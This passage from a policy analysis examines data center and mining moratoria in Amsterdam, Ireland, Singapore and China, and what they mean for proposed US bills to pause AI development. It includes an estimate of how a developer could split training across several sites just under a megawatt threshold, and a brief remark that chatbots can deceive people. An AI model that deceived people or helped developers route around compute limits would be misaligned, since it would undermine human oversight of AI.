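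The length of the pause could matter more in future cases. Half of the moratoria in Bommarito's collection last 365 days or less, within the year the Supreme Court mentioned. New York's 2026 order has no end date, and some of the state's towns have adopted three-year pauses. Even a developer who won would normally receive money, and the government could keep the ban if it paid.

### Pauses that ended before a ruling

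A lawsuit challenging a pause often takes longer than the pause itself. The table lists seven pauses that have ended and shows whether a court ruled on each one's validity while it was in force.

| Pause | In force | Ruling before it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Plattsburgh's mining moratorium | March 2018 to February 2019 | None known |
| Singapore | 2019 to 2022 | None known |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to July 2020 | None known |
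| New York's mining law | November 2022 to November 2024 | None known |
| British Columbia's first suspension | December 2022 to June 2024 | Upheld in February 2024 |
| Hill County, Texas | May to June 2026 | None; county repealed it after a suit |
| Logan County, Illinois | From May 2026, for a few weeks | None; county's lawyer declared it invalid |

Only the challenge to British Columbia's 18-month suspension produced a ruling before the pause ended, and that came 13 months in. The appeal court ruled eight months after the suspension expired. Companies had reasons besides this delay not to sue. Haarlemmermeer's decision, for example, allowed no appeal. Plattsburgh's main dispute with a miner was over a deposit, and nobody appears to have sued over New York's 2026 order.

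Courts may also refuse to hear a case about a rule that no longer applies, because a decision would have no practical effect. British Columbia and BC Hydro asked the court to dismiss the appeal on this ground. BC Hydro cited a 2024 Alberta ruling in which judges declined to review a rescinded COVID-19 order even though a similar regulation had replaced it. Riley heard the appeal anyway, because Conifex hoped to use a favorable ruling to recover its place in the connection queue. BC Hydro said that restoring that place would be impractical or even impossible, because a project's position can change when other projects move up or when the applicant alters its plans.

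A company can ask for an injunction, an order that blocks a rule until the case is over. In US federal courts, it must show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The Grant County miners asked for an injunction in 2019 and failed. According to the law blog internetcases, the appeals court accepted that being driven out of business could count as such harm, but found too little evidence that the new rates would do that to the miners. A large data center company would find it even harder to show that a year's delay at one site threatened its survival.

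## What pauses did to the amount and location of computing

A pause in one place may move computing without changing the total amount, because a company that cannot build there can often build elsewhere. It may also delay computing, so that the same machines start work later, or reduce it, so that some machines never run anywhere. A city government worried about its own power lines may not care which of these happens, but it matters to anyone who wants less computing worldwide.

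Measuring a pause's effect on the amount and location of computing requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the pause, which nobody can observe. Comparing capacity before and after is a poor substitute. A large data center takes years to plan and build, so most of those that open during a one-year pause got their permits before it began. Existing sites can also keep increasing their power use up to the limits in their contracts, as they did in Dublin. Capacity can therefore rise throughout a pause and still end up lower than it would have been without the pause.

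The comparison can also make a ban look more effective than it was. The computing power of the Bitcoin network fell by about 12% between December 2025 and the summer of 2026. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes this mainly to the price of Bitcoin, which had halved. If a large country had banned mining that December, the ban would have seemed to succeed even if it had no effect.

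Only Bitcoin has a public measure of the computing itself. The figures available for data centers measure electricity use or power capacity, which track computing imperfectly because newer chips do more work with the same power.

### Amsterdam

Operators added 51 MW of data center capacity in the Amsterdam market in 2020, although the freeze lasted until July, according to the Dutch Data Center Association (2021). The property firm CBRE expected a record 71 MW in 2021. Most of these projects probably had their permits before the freeze or were outside the area it covered. Edgar van Essen, who runs the operator Switch, told DCD that the two municipalities under the freeze made up less than 20% of the Amsterdam area.

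In 2023 Amsterdam added 62 MW of capacity, more than in 2020 but the least of Europe's five main markets. London, the next lowest, added 82 MW. No new capacity opened in Amsterdam in the first quarter of 2024. That summer, Andrew Jay of CBRE said the city was still Europe's third-largest market but that Paris was about to overtake it.

The trade association's account of the damage changed between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 it wrote that the industry had "greatly benefited" from the clarity of the new rules, and it counted plans for 211,000 square meters of new data center space in the Netherlands, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. By 2024 it was reporting that the moratorium had sent much of the international demand, especially for large blocks of space, to other parts of Europe. The association had helped write the 2020 rules and was fighting new restrictions in 2024, so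 each account suited its interests at the time.

Both accounts involve displacement, first within the Netherlands and then across Europe. But a one-year freeze in two municipalities cannot explain all of Amsterdam's decline. By 2023 the country also had its national limit on hyperscale sites, and the region's grid was full. Van Essen thought the freeze had done lasting harm to the city's reputation, because American investors who read that Amsterdam was closed would not check which municipalities the freeze covered. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

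### Ireland

Ireland has better figures because its Central Statistics Office publishes data centers' metered electricity use. The table gives this use in gigawatt-hours (GWh), each equal to a million kilowatt-hours. The regulator began restricting new connections in late November 2021.

| Year | Data centers' use (GWh) | Growth on the year before | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 9% |
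| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centers' electricity use rose by 86% between the last quarter of 2021 and the last quarter of 2025, while almost no newcomer in Dublin could get a connection. All other customers used only about 3% more in 2025 than in 2021. The largest annual increase in data centers' use, 1,261 GWh, came in 2022, the first full year of the restriction. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* reports that the statistics office attributed this increase partly to existing data centers using more electricity and partly to new ones joining the grid. The new ones had presumably signed their contracts before the rules changed.

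Growth then slowed, with annual totals of 634 GWh in 2024 and 690 GWh in 2025. This may be the first visible effect of the restriction, since a contract refused in 2022 would have become a working data center a few years later. Existing customers could instead have been expanding more slowly. The annual totals cannot separate the two explanations, and nobody appears to have traced where the refused developers went.

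The 2025 total equals a constant load of about 875 MW, less than half of what data centers had under contract. It is nearly a fifth below the regulator's forecast for the year. Part of the gap may come from how the statistics office identifies data centers, which it does partly by searching customer records for the names of known operators.

### Singapore, Johor and Batam

Singapore's pause is the usual example of displacement because two cheaper places are close by. Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway, had only 10 MW of data center capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor* (2024). White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* gives average growth of 145% a year in Johor's working capacity from 2019 to 2024. Growth at that rate to 397 MW at the end of the period implies that Johor had 4 or 5 MW when the pause began.

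Many published figures for Johor are much higher because they include unbuilt sites. For example, Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential* reports that the state grew from 10 MW in 2019 to 1,300 MW in 2022. The table lists working capacity separately.

| | Early in the pause | Working in 2025 | Planned or under construction in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 1,000 MW (2021) | 1,072 MW (January) | 445 MW |
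| Johor | 10 MW (start of 2021) | 487 MW (July) | Over 5,000 MW |
| Batam | A few small telecom sites | About 6 MW in full use (August) | 250 MW planned at the main site, 80 MW of it in development |

The Singapore figures for 2025 come from DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), a market report. The Johor figures are from BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), a republished DCD feature, and the Batam figures are from JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025).

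DC Byte's count also casts some doubt on how much Singapore's capacity grew. The government reported over 1,400 MW in February 2026, about 400 MW more than in 2021. But a year earlier, DC Byte had counted only 1,072 MW in operation. Its total of 1,429 MW also included sites under construction and projects that had secured what they needed but had not started building. If officials counted in a similar way, much of the apparent growth was capacity not yet in operation.

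AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium and puts the gain at US$35 billion. The timing supports this less clearly. Johor still had almost no data centre capacity 18 months into the pause, when much of the spillover was going to the area around Kuala Lumpur. Most of Johor's capacity opened after Singapore began taking applications again in July 2022. However, some of those projects presumably started during the pause, and Singapore has continued to ration new capacity.

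Batam is an Indonesian island about as close to Singapore as Johor is. It offers tax holidays of up to 20 years, and its data link to Singapore has a delay of under two milliseconds, according to Data Centre Magazine (2025). Developers bought land there during the pause, but DC Byte still describes the market as "nascent", so low taxes and proximity to a closed market were evidently not enough to make Batam a major data center location.

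Johor had other advantages, including about 26 times as much land as Singapore and cheaper water and electricity. In August 2023 the local power company launched a fast track that promised to supply data centers within 12 months, instead of the usual 36 to 48. Demand for AI also grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of Johor's data centers have more than 100 MW of capacity, and developers designed many of them for AI. Singapore's last approvals before the pause averaged 55 MW each, so many of these sites might never have been built there even without the pause.

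At its old rate of 154 MW a year, Singapore would have approved about 1,080 MW in the seven years from mid-2019. It awarded about 280 MW, roughly 800 MW less. JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies that about 875 MW was working in mid-2026. On this rough estimate, demand diverted by the pause could account for most of the capacity running in Johor, but only a small part of what developers plan. The pause probably brought Johor its first large customers, and cheap land, quick grid connections and AI explain most of the remaining growth.

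### China's mining ban

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021 is the largest test of a stop on computing. By one estimate China had about 75% of the world's Bitcoin mining, and the authorities closed sites that were already running. The ban's effect is easier to measure than the effect of a pause on data centers. The Bitcoin network's hash rate is the number of calculations all its machines make per second, and analysts can estimate it from how quickly the machines produce new blocks of transactions.

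*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall in Bitcoin's hash rate at 51%, from a peak on May 15 to a low around the start of July. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion calculations per second, on June 27. It describes 194 EH/s as almost the level before the ban, which implies a fall of about 70%. Estimates for a single day depend partly on luck, so about half is the safer figure.

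The hash rate was almost back to its old level by December 21, about seven months after the peak, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. If it fell and recovered in roughly straight lines, the ban removed about two months' worth of computing at the May rate. The loss was larger if the network would otherwise have kept growing.

Bitcoin mining recovered so completely after China's ban because of how Bitcoin pays miners. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that the number of new coins does not depend on how many machines are competing for them. If half the machines stop, each of the others can expect to earn about twice as much. The ban therefore gave miners outside China a strong reason to expand, and it left Chinese owners with idle machines to sell or move.

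Many of the machines went to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and local mining companies receiving a large number of calls from owners who wanted to relocate. By August 2021 Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's hash rate. Power cuts and an internet shutdown followed, and the government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered mines. Kazakhstan's share had fallen to 13% by January 2022.

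The United States gained the most. Its hash rate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. But American mining had already been growing quickly, from 16 EH/s in January 2021, so China's ban did not cause all of the later increase. Russia's hash rate fell between August 2021 and January 2022, although its abundant energy and long border with China had made it seem an obvious destination.

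Some mining also continued in China. In the Cambridge figures, the country's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22% in September, and was 21% in January 2022. The center doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many kept running all summer, hid their location with foreign proxy servers, and later felt safe enough to switch to Chinese ones.

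The 21% to 22% figure is a rough estimate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance works out where miners are from their internet addresses, which three or four mining pools provide in summary form. Its *Methodology* explains that these pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate and that most of them were once headquartered in China. The same method gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, though the center knows of no significant mining in either country.

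More recent estimates also put a good deal of mining in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives it 14.1% of the world total in late 2025, and Philpot gives 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, for mid-2026. That hash rate is twice that of the entire network at its low in June 2021, though modern machines use much less electricity per calculation. Miners have taken advantage of cheap power and a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Despite its powers of enforcement, China's government has not ended mining in five years, but it has cut the country's share from a majority to about an eighth.

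### How fast miners and AI data centers can move

Ibañez and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that miners could relocate within 55 days. After the Chinese ban, the network's computing power took about four times that long to return to its peak. Miners had to find buildings and electricity for their machines. A shortage of new chips can also slow a recovery, though in 2021 the idle Chinese machines made up for some of the shortage.

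An AI developer that needs a new site has to wait much longer for the same things. Malaysia's fast track takes a year to supply power, and its ordinary process takes three or four. In Dublin and Amsterdam, a new applicant would wait until the 2030s. Construction can be quicker. Data Centre Magazine gives nine months from groundbreaking to opening for a data center in Batam, but the site is small, and its second phase will add only 20 MW. JLL estimates that 57% of data center projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, for reasons that included grid connections, equipment and objections from residents.

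Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI computing can be faster than building a new data center, because the mine already has land and a power connection. By mid-2026, publicly traded mining companies had announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot. Installing cooling and networking for AI still takes time, but the companies avoid the wait for power. A pause that covers only new grid connections would not prevent these conversions.

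AI chips themselves are fairly easy to move or sell. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else, while Ethereum miners in 2021 mostly used graphics processors (GPUs), the general type of chip that AI developers also use. Ju and colleagues studied how evenly miners shared the work on each network and found that Bitcoin took over six months to return to its earlier spread. They argue that Ethereum coped better because owners could resell GPUs, use them for other work or rent them out through the cloud. But China also had a much larger share of Bitcoin mining than of Ethereum mining, and two currencies are too few to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the chips.

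Export rules can make AI chips harder to move, but a developer may be able to move its work to the chips instead. According to the DCD feature on Johor, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips there. An AI company can do this within days if another data center has suitable chips to spare, but a stop could delay it for years if it has to build that data center first.

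### A stop in one place and in many

A pause in one place is likely to move computing elsewhere when another place has land and power available. The authority that imposed it still protects its own grid, which may be enough for a city like Amsterdam. World computing falls only during the move, and a company already developing several sites may lose very little time.

A local ban can defeat a broader goal, such as cutting emissions, by moving the work elsewhere. Ibañez and colleagues calculated that a ban on Bitcoin mining in New York would raise the network's carbon emissions by 1.5 million metric tons a year, because miners elsewhere use dirtier power. Their calculation assumes a ban on all mining in the state, so it only partly supports the Business Council's objection to the state's much narrower 2022 law.

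If many places stopped at once, companies would have to compete for the remaining sites, which might fill up quickly. Kazakhstan had power cuts within months of the miners' arrival, and by mid-2026 it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. Johor has had similar but milder trouble. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that data centers could account for 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet new projects, and the committee rejected 30% of applications. In late 2025 the state banned the types of data center that use the most water. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that inquiries about Thailand were now increasing.

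No case shows what would happen if operators had nowhere else to go. Ibañez and colleagues also modeled a ban across the whole European Union, but they assumed that all the mining would move elsewhere, so their model cannot show whether a wide ban would reduce the total. Under such a ban, AI might shrink more than mining did, because it has no fixed reward for the remaining operators to share. Scarcity would still raise the price of computing, as it raised rents in Singapore during the pause, and any country without a ban could profit from the higher price.

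Governments may also exempt themselves. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose 20% in a quarter, probably because the state does most of the country's mining. A stop that covers only new permits takes a long time to have an effect. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025, and its hash rate was still 35% higher a year later. Irish data centers could more than double their electricity use under their existing contracts. Even if every country stopped approving new sites on the same day, computing would probably keep growing for several years, unless the stop also covered unused power contracts and new chips in existing buildings.

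## Whether these pauses are precedents for halting AI development

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers throughout the United States. Unlike the officials behind earlier pauses, Sanders wants to slow AI down. His office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

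Environmental campaigners came up with the idea of a national pause. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025, and most people dismissed it at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That December, more than 200 groups asked congressional leaders for a federal moratorium because of electricity bills and climate change. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that he is also one of the few to justify a data center moratorium on AI safety grounds.

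When New York paused large data centers in July 2026, Sanders cited "existential threats" among the reasons to slow down. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the industry worried less about New York itself than about "the precedent". According to Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, he meant that any other state might now do the same. It is harder to say whether a pause adopted to protect the grid is also a precedent for halting AI development because of its dangers.

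### The national moratorium bill

The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* are mostly about AI itself. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10% to 20%. They also cite the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They mention electricity use only once, in a passage about Meta's site in Louisiana.

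The bill covers any site whose operator develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or racks able to draw at least 20 kilowatts (kW) each. This second test could cover a large scientific supercomputer not used for AI.

The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and share the industry's wealth with the public. These laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' bills or harming the environment, and let host communities refuse them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time without meeting these conditions, but anyone who wanted to resume building would have to win a vote there.

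To limit displacement, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to have all of these laws, so the United States would in effect stop exporting AI chips. The export ban also has no end date and would continue after the moratorium ended.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, but not the number of chips or what the operator is training. The secretary could demand information and inspect sites, but the routine reports would not show whether a halt on construction was slowing AI.

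Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on June 24 with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support for it. But Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had just endorsed a national moratorium, and in July he threatened to pursue one if Democrats won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

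Democrats won both houses in November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming members urged Congress on November 17 to pass the bill. Neither version appears to have left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Sponsors can reintroduce them, and Pallone may then chair one of the two House committees that LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists as responsible for the bill. President Trump could still veto it, and supporters would then need two-thirds of each house to override him.

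### Stopping construction and stopping use

Under a ban on construction and upgrades, a company could still train any model in a data center it already has. The moratorium bill's federal review would not prevent this, because it would apply only before a product's release, and a company could keep a dangerous model for internal use. Two other 2026 bills deal with use directly.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
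|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced or unveiled | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| What it would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Particular AI models, in an emergency | Superintelligence for good; other advanced AI development for a time |
| Who would decide | Congress | Department of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Heaviest penalty | None set for building | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison |

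The Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut off their most powerful models. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

Accounts differ on when the department could act. Lieu's office, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), refers to systems that could cause catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware refers to a deployed model that causes such harm. If the Tom's Hardware account is correct, the department might have no power over a model still in training.

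The superintelligence bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, is much closer to a halt on AI development. Companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

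### What a threshold in megawatts catches

Most data center pauses set their limits in megawatts, which are a rough guide to AI training capacity. At a PUE of 1.2, a site at New York's 50 MW threshold delivers about 42 MW to its computing equipment. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 to 140 kW. Including storage and networking, each chip needs about 2 kW, so the site could power around 21,000 chips.

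The largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It had an estimated 946 MW for computing equipment alone. That is enough power for about 473,000 chips at 2 kW each, 23 times as many as the 50 MW site could run.

The table converts these numbers into training times. It assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. Developers rarely publish how many operations they use, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may well have used more operations than Grok 4, so the last row shows a run ten times as large.

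| Training run | 20 MW site (8,300 chips) | 50 MW site (21,000 chips) | Colossus 2 (473,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 weeks | 11 days | 12 hours |
| Grok 4 | 23 months | 9 months | 12 days |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 19 years | 7.6 years | 4 months |

A developer with a 49 MW site, just small enough to fall outside New York's order, could therefore repeat Grok 4's training in a little over nine months. With six such sites in different towns, the developer could finish in under seven weeks if the links between them were fast enough. Splitting a run across sites is a realistic way around a threshold, since Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. For the largest run in the table, a developer would need about 20 of these sites to finish within five months, and assembling them would be slow and conspicuous.

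The threshold also covers data centers that don't train AI models, such as a 60 MW site for video streaming or one that only runs chatbots. And it doesn't account for improvements in chips. Replacing the generation of Nvidia chips sold before Blackwell with Blackwell chips could raise a site's computing by about three-quarters without using more power. The national bill's ban on upgrading would probably cover this, but New York's order may not.

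A law could instead set its limit in training operations, as the EU's AI Act does by placing extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The 20 MW site would pass that threshold in two weeks. Such a limit applies wherever the training takes place, but it is harder to check. A utility knows how much power a building draws, but officials would have to inspect the developer's records to learn how many operations went into a model.

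### The case for the precedent

People who study compute governance, the regulation of AI through control of computing, have long seen large data centers as a good place to intervene. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that officials can detect and count compute and deny access to it, and that very few companies supply the chips. Anton Leicht, who writes about international AI policy and opposes a pause, agrees that frontier AI depends on a few companies with infrastructure that governments can track, and concedes in *Press Play To Continue* that shutting down this supply chain would be costly but possible.

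The pauses add evidence that governments can act quickly. Haarlemmermeer's freeze, for example, took effect the day after the council voted, and the council did not first have to prove that a particular facility would do harm. Plattsburgh and Haarlemmermeer are small places with ordinary planning departments, so a national government would almost certainly have the administrative capacity to stop construction.

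Moratoria have also become politically easier to propose. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, though only Maine's and New York's had reached a governor, and neither governor signed. Republican support is growing too. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, plans to propose a moratorium, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). But New Hampshire has almost no data centers, so it would be giving up much less than a state like Virginia would.

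### Objections and replies

The reasons for these pauses were local, and zoning boards and grid regulators have their powers for particular purposes. A town that refused a building permit because AI might endanger humanity would probably be acting outside those purposes, and a developer could challenge it as RCM Hill challenged Hill County. A national legislature could avoid this problem by writing a law specifically to address AI risk. The local cases are better evidence that construction can be stopped than that a court would accept AI risk as the reason.

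In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, Omaar (2026) writes for the Center for Data Innovation that none of the worries behind the bill, including existential risk, "lead to halting data center construction". This goes too far about existential risk. If larger training runs make AI more dangerous, limiting the data centers where companies can run them is at least a relevant response.

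China's mining ban is the only major case in which a government closed sites already in use. Under a pause like New York's, Colossus 2 could still train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute every four months. But a freeze on construction and upgrades would eventually restrict the largest training runs. A run that needed a hundred times Grok 4's compute would occupy Colossus 2 for more than three years. Better algorithms would weaken this limit because developers could do more with the same chips, and developers could apply those algorithms on a larger scale as soon as the freeze ended.

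**Development would move abroad.** Leicht thinks that after an American pause, the chips, money and talent would move to countries that U.S. voters cannot influence. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, objects that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China".

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the relocation of projects as a reason for a national moratorium. Developers have responded to local moratoria by choosing neighboring districts with weaker rules, and a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line. A federal moratorium would prevent relocation within the United States, but not to other countries.

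The bill's export ban is meant to prevent that. It would make moving quickly difficult because most AI developers depend on American-designed chips. Leicht replies that the supply chain would relocate over time and that companies could gather chips already abroad. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause but a weaker one against a pause of a year or two, because building a chip industry takes longer than that. Leicht argues that a pause would work only with an enforceable treaty, which one uncooperative country could spoil. The moratorium bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown if others slowed down too. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

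**The coalition cares about other things.** Leicht also predicts that Congress would keep the popular parts of a moratorium and drop the provisions that matter for safety, such as the export ban. The November event gives this prediction some support. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke there about energy prices, the grid, and air and water. Ocasio-Cortez's office raised surveillance and sexual deepfakes in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

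Leicht was less accurate about moderates. He expected them to oppose the bill to show that they were not against technology. Several did, but within three months Pallone, one of the most powerful moderates in the House, had endorsed a national moratorium. Pallone wants either guardrails for the technology or a halt to construction, so a deal that ended the halt might have little to do with catastrophic risk.

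**A pause does not set policy by itself.** Critics on the left want public control over how AI develops, and Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that moratoria will not produce it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts that a moratorium can work if officials use the time to gather data and make the industry more transparent. Haarlemmermeer used its freeze to write a zoning plan, while New York's mining moratorium expired before the state's study was ready.

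### What a lawful halt would need

A government that wanted to halt AI development because of the risk would first need a law that names that risk. Even the judge who upheld British Columbia's temporary suspension thought a complete moratorium would need new legislation. American courts are likely to be at least as demanding. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. An emergency order would be faster than a statute, but a president also needs legal authority to issue one. In 1952 the court ruled that President Truman lacked the authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

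The law would also have to give officials power over how data centers are used, not just whether they are built. Officials would need to know which companies have enough chips for a dangerous training run, and be able to inspect them and order a run to stop. Grid operators already have a crude power of this kind. In Ireland they can order most data centers to cut their demand in an emergency, but only to protect the electricity supply. A halt that relied on cutting off electricity would also shut down hospitals' and banks' computing in the same building, and a site with its own generators could keep running.

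Finally, the law would need a test for ending the halt. New York's current pause ends when officials complete a study and their findings, which anyone can verify. The moratorium bill would instead end its halt only after Congress passed several ambitious laws, many of them about jobs and wealth. A company could show that its model was safe and still have to wait for a law on union labor. The bill's findings quote a narrower test from Hinton and others, who want to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Under that test, someone would still have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

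The superintelligence bill would lift its temporary pause once the new department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. That would give officials a definite task, but the department would have to be set up first.

The bill's permanent ban could cover some models already on sale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Casar said that the ban also covers warning signs such as the capacity to deceive humans. Existing chatbots can deceive humans, so the department would have to set a threshold before anyone could tell what was illegal.

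### Federal pressure to build faster

The Trump administration wants more data centers and has been speeding up federal permits for them, as Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026) noted. In September Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". The day after Governor Hochul paused large data centers in New York, Trump demanded that the state reverse the decision. Hochul refused within hours, according to *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (Stan, 2026).

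The administration has also intervened in court. In Mississippi, the NAACP and other groups sued xAI for running dozens of gas turbines at a data center without an air permit. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the data center was "critical to the economy" and to the military. It said that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided xAI did not need one, as Daly and Condon (2026) reported in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*. New York used the same kind of permit to restrict mining, but requiring a permit does not restrain a project that the permitting authority wants to go ahead.

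Some restrictions could make data centers easier to build. In March, technology companies signed a voluntary pledge with the White House to buy, bring or build the power their data centers need. The House has since passed a bill, by a wide margin, that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). These measures address the complaint about electricity bills that led to Plattsburgh's moratorium and many later ones. A company that generates its own power may also not need the grid connection that regulators in Dublin withheld. As developers get better at avoiding harm to their neighbors, local permits will become less useful to people who want to stop AI for other reasons.
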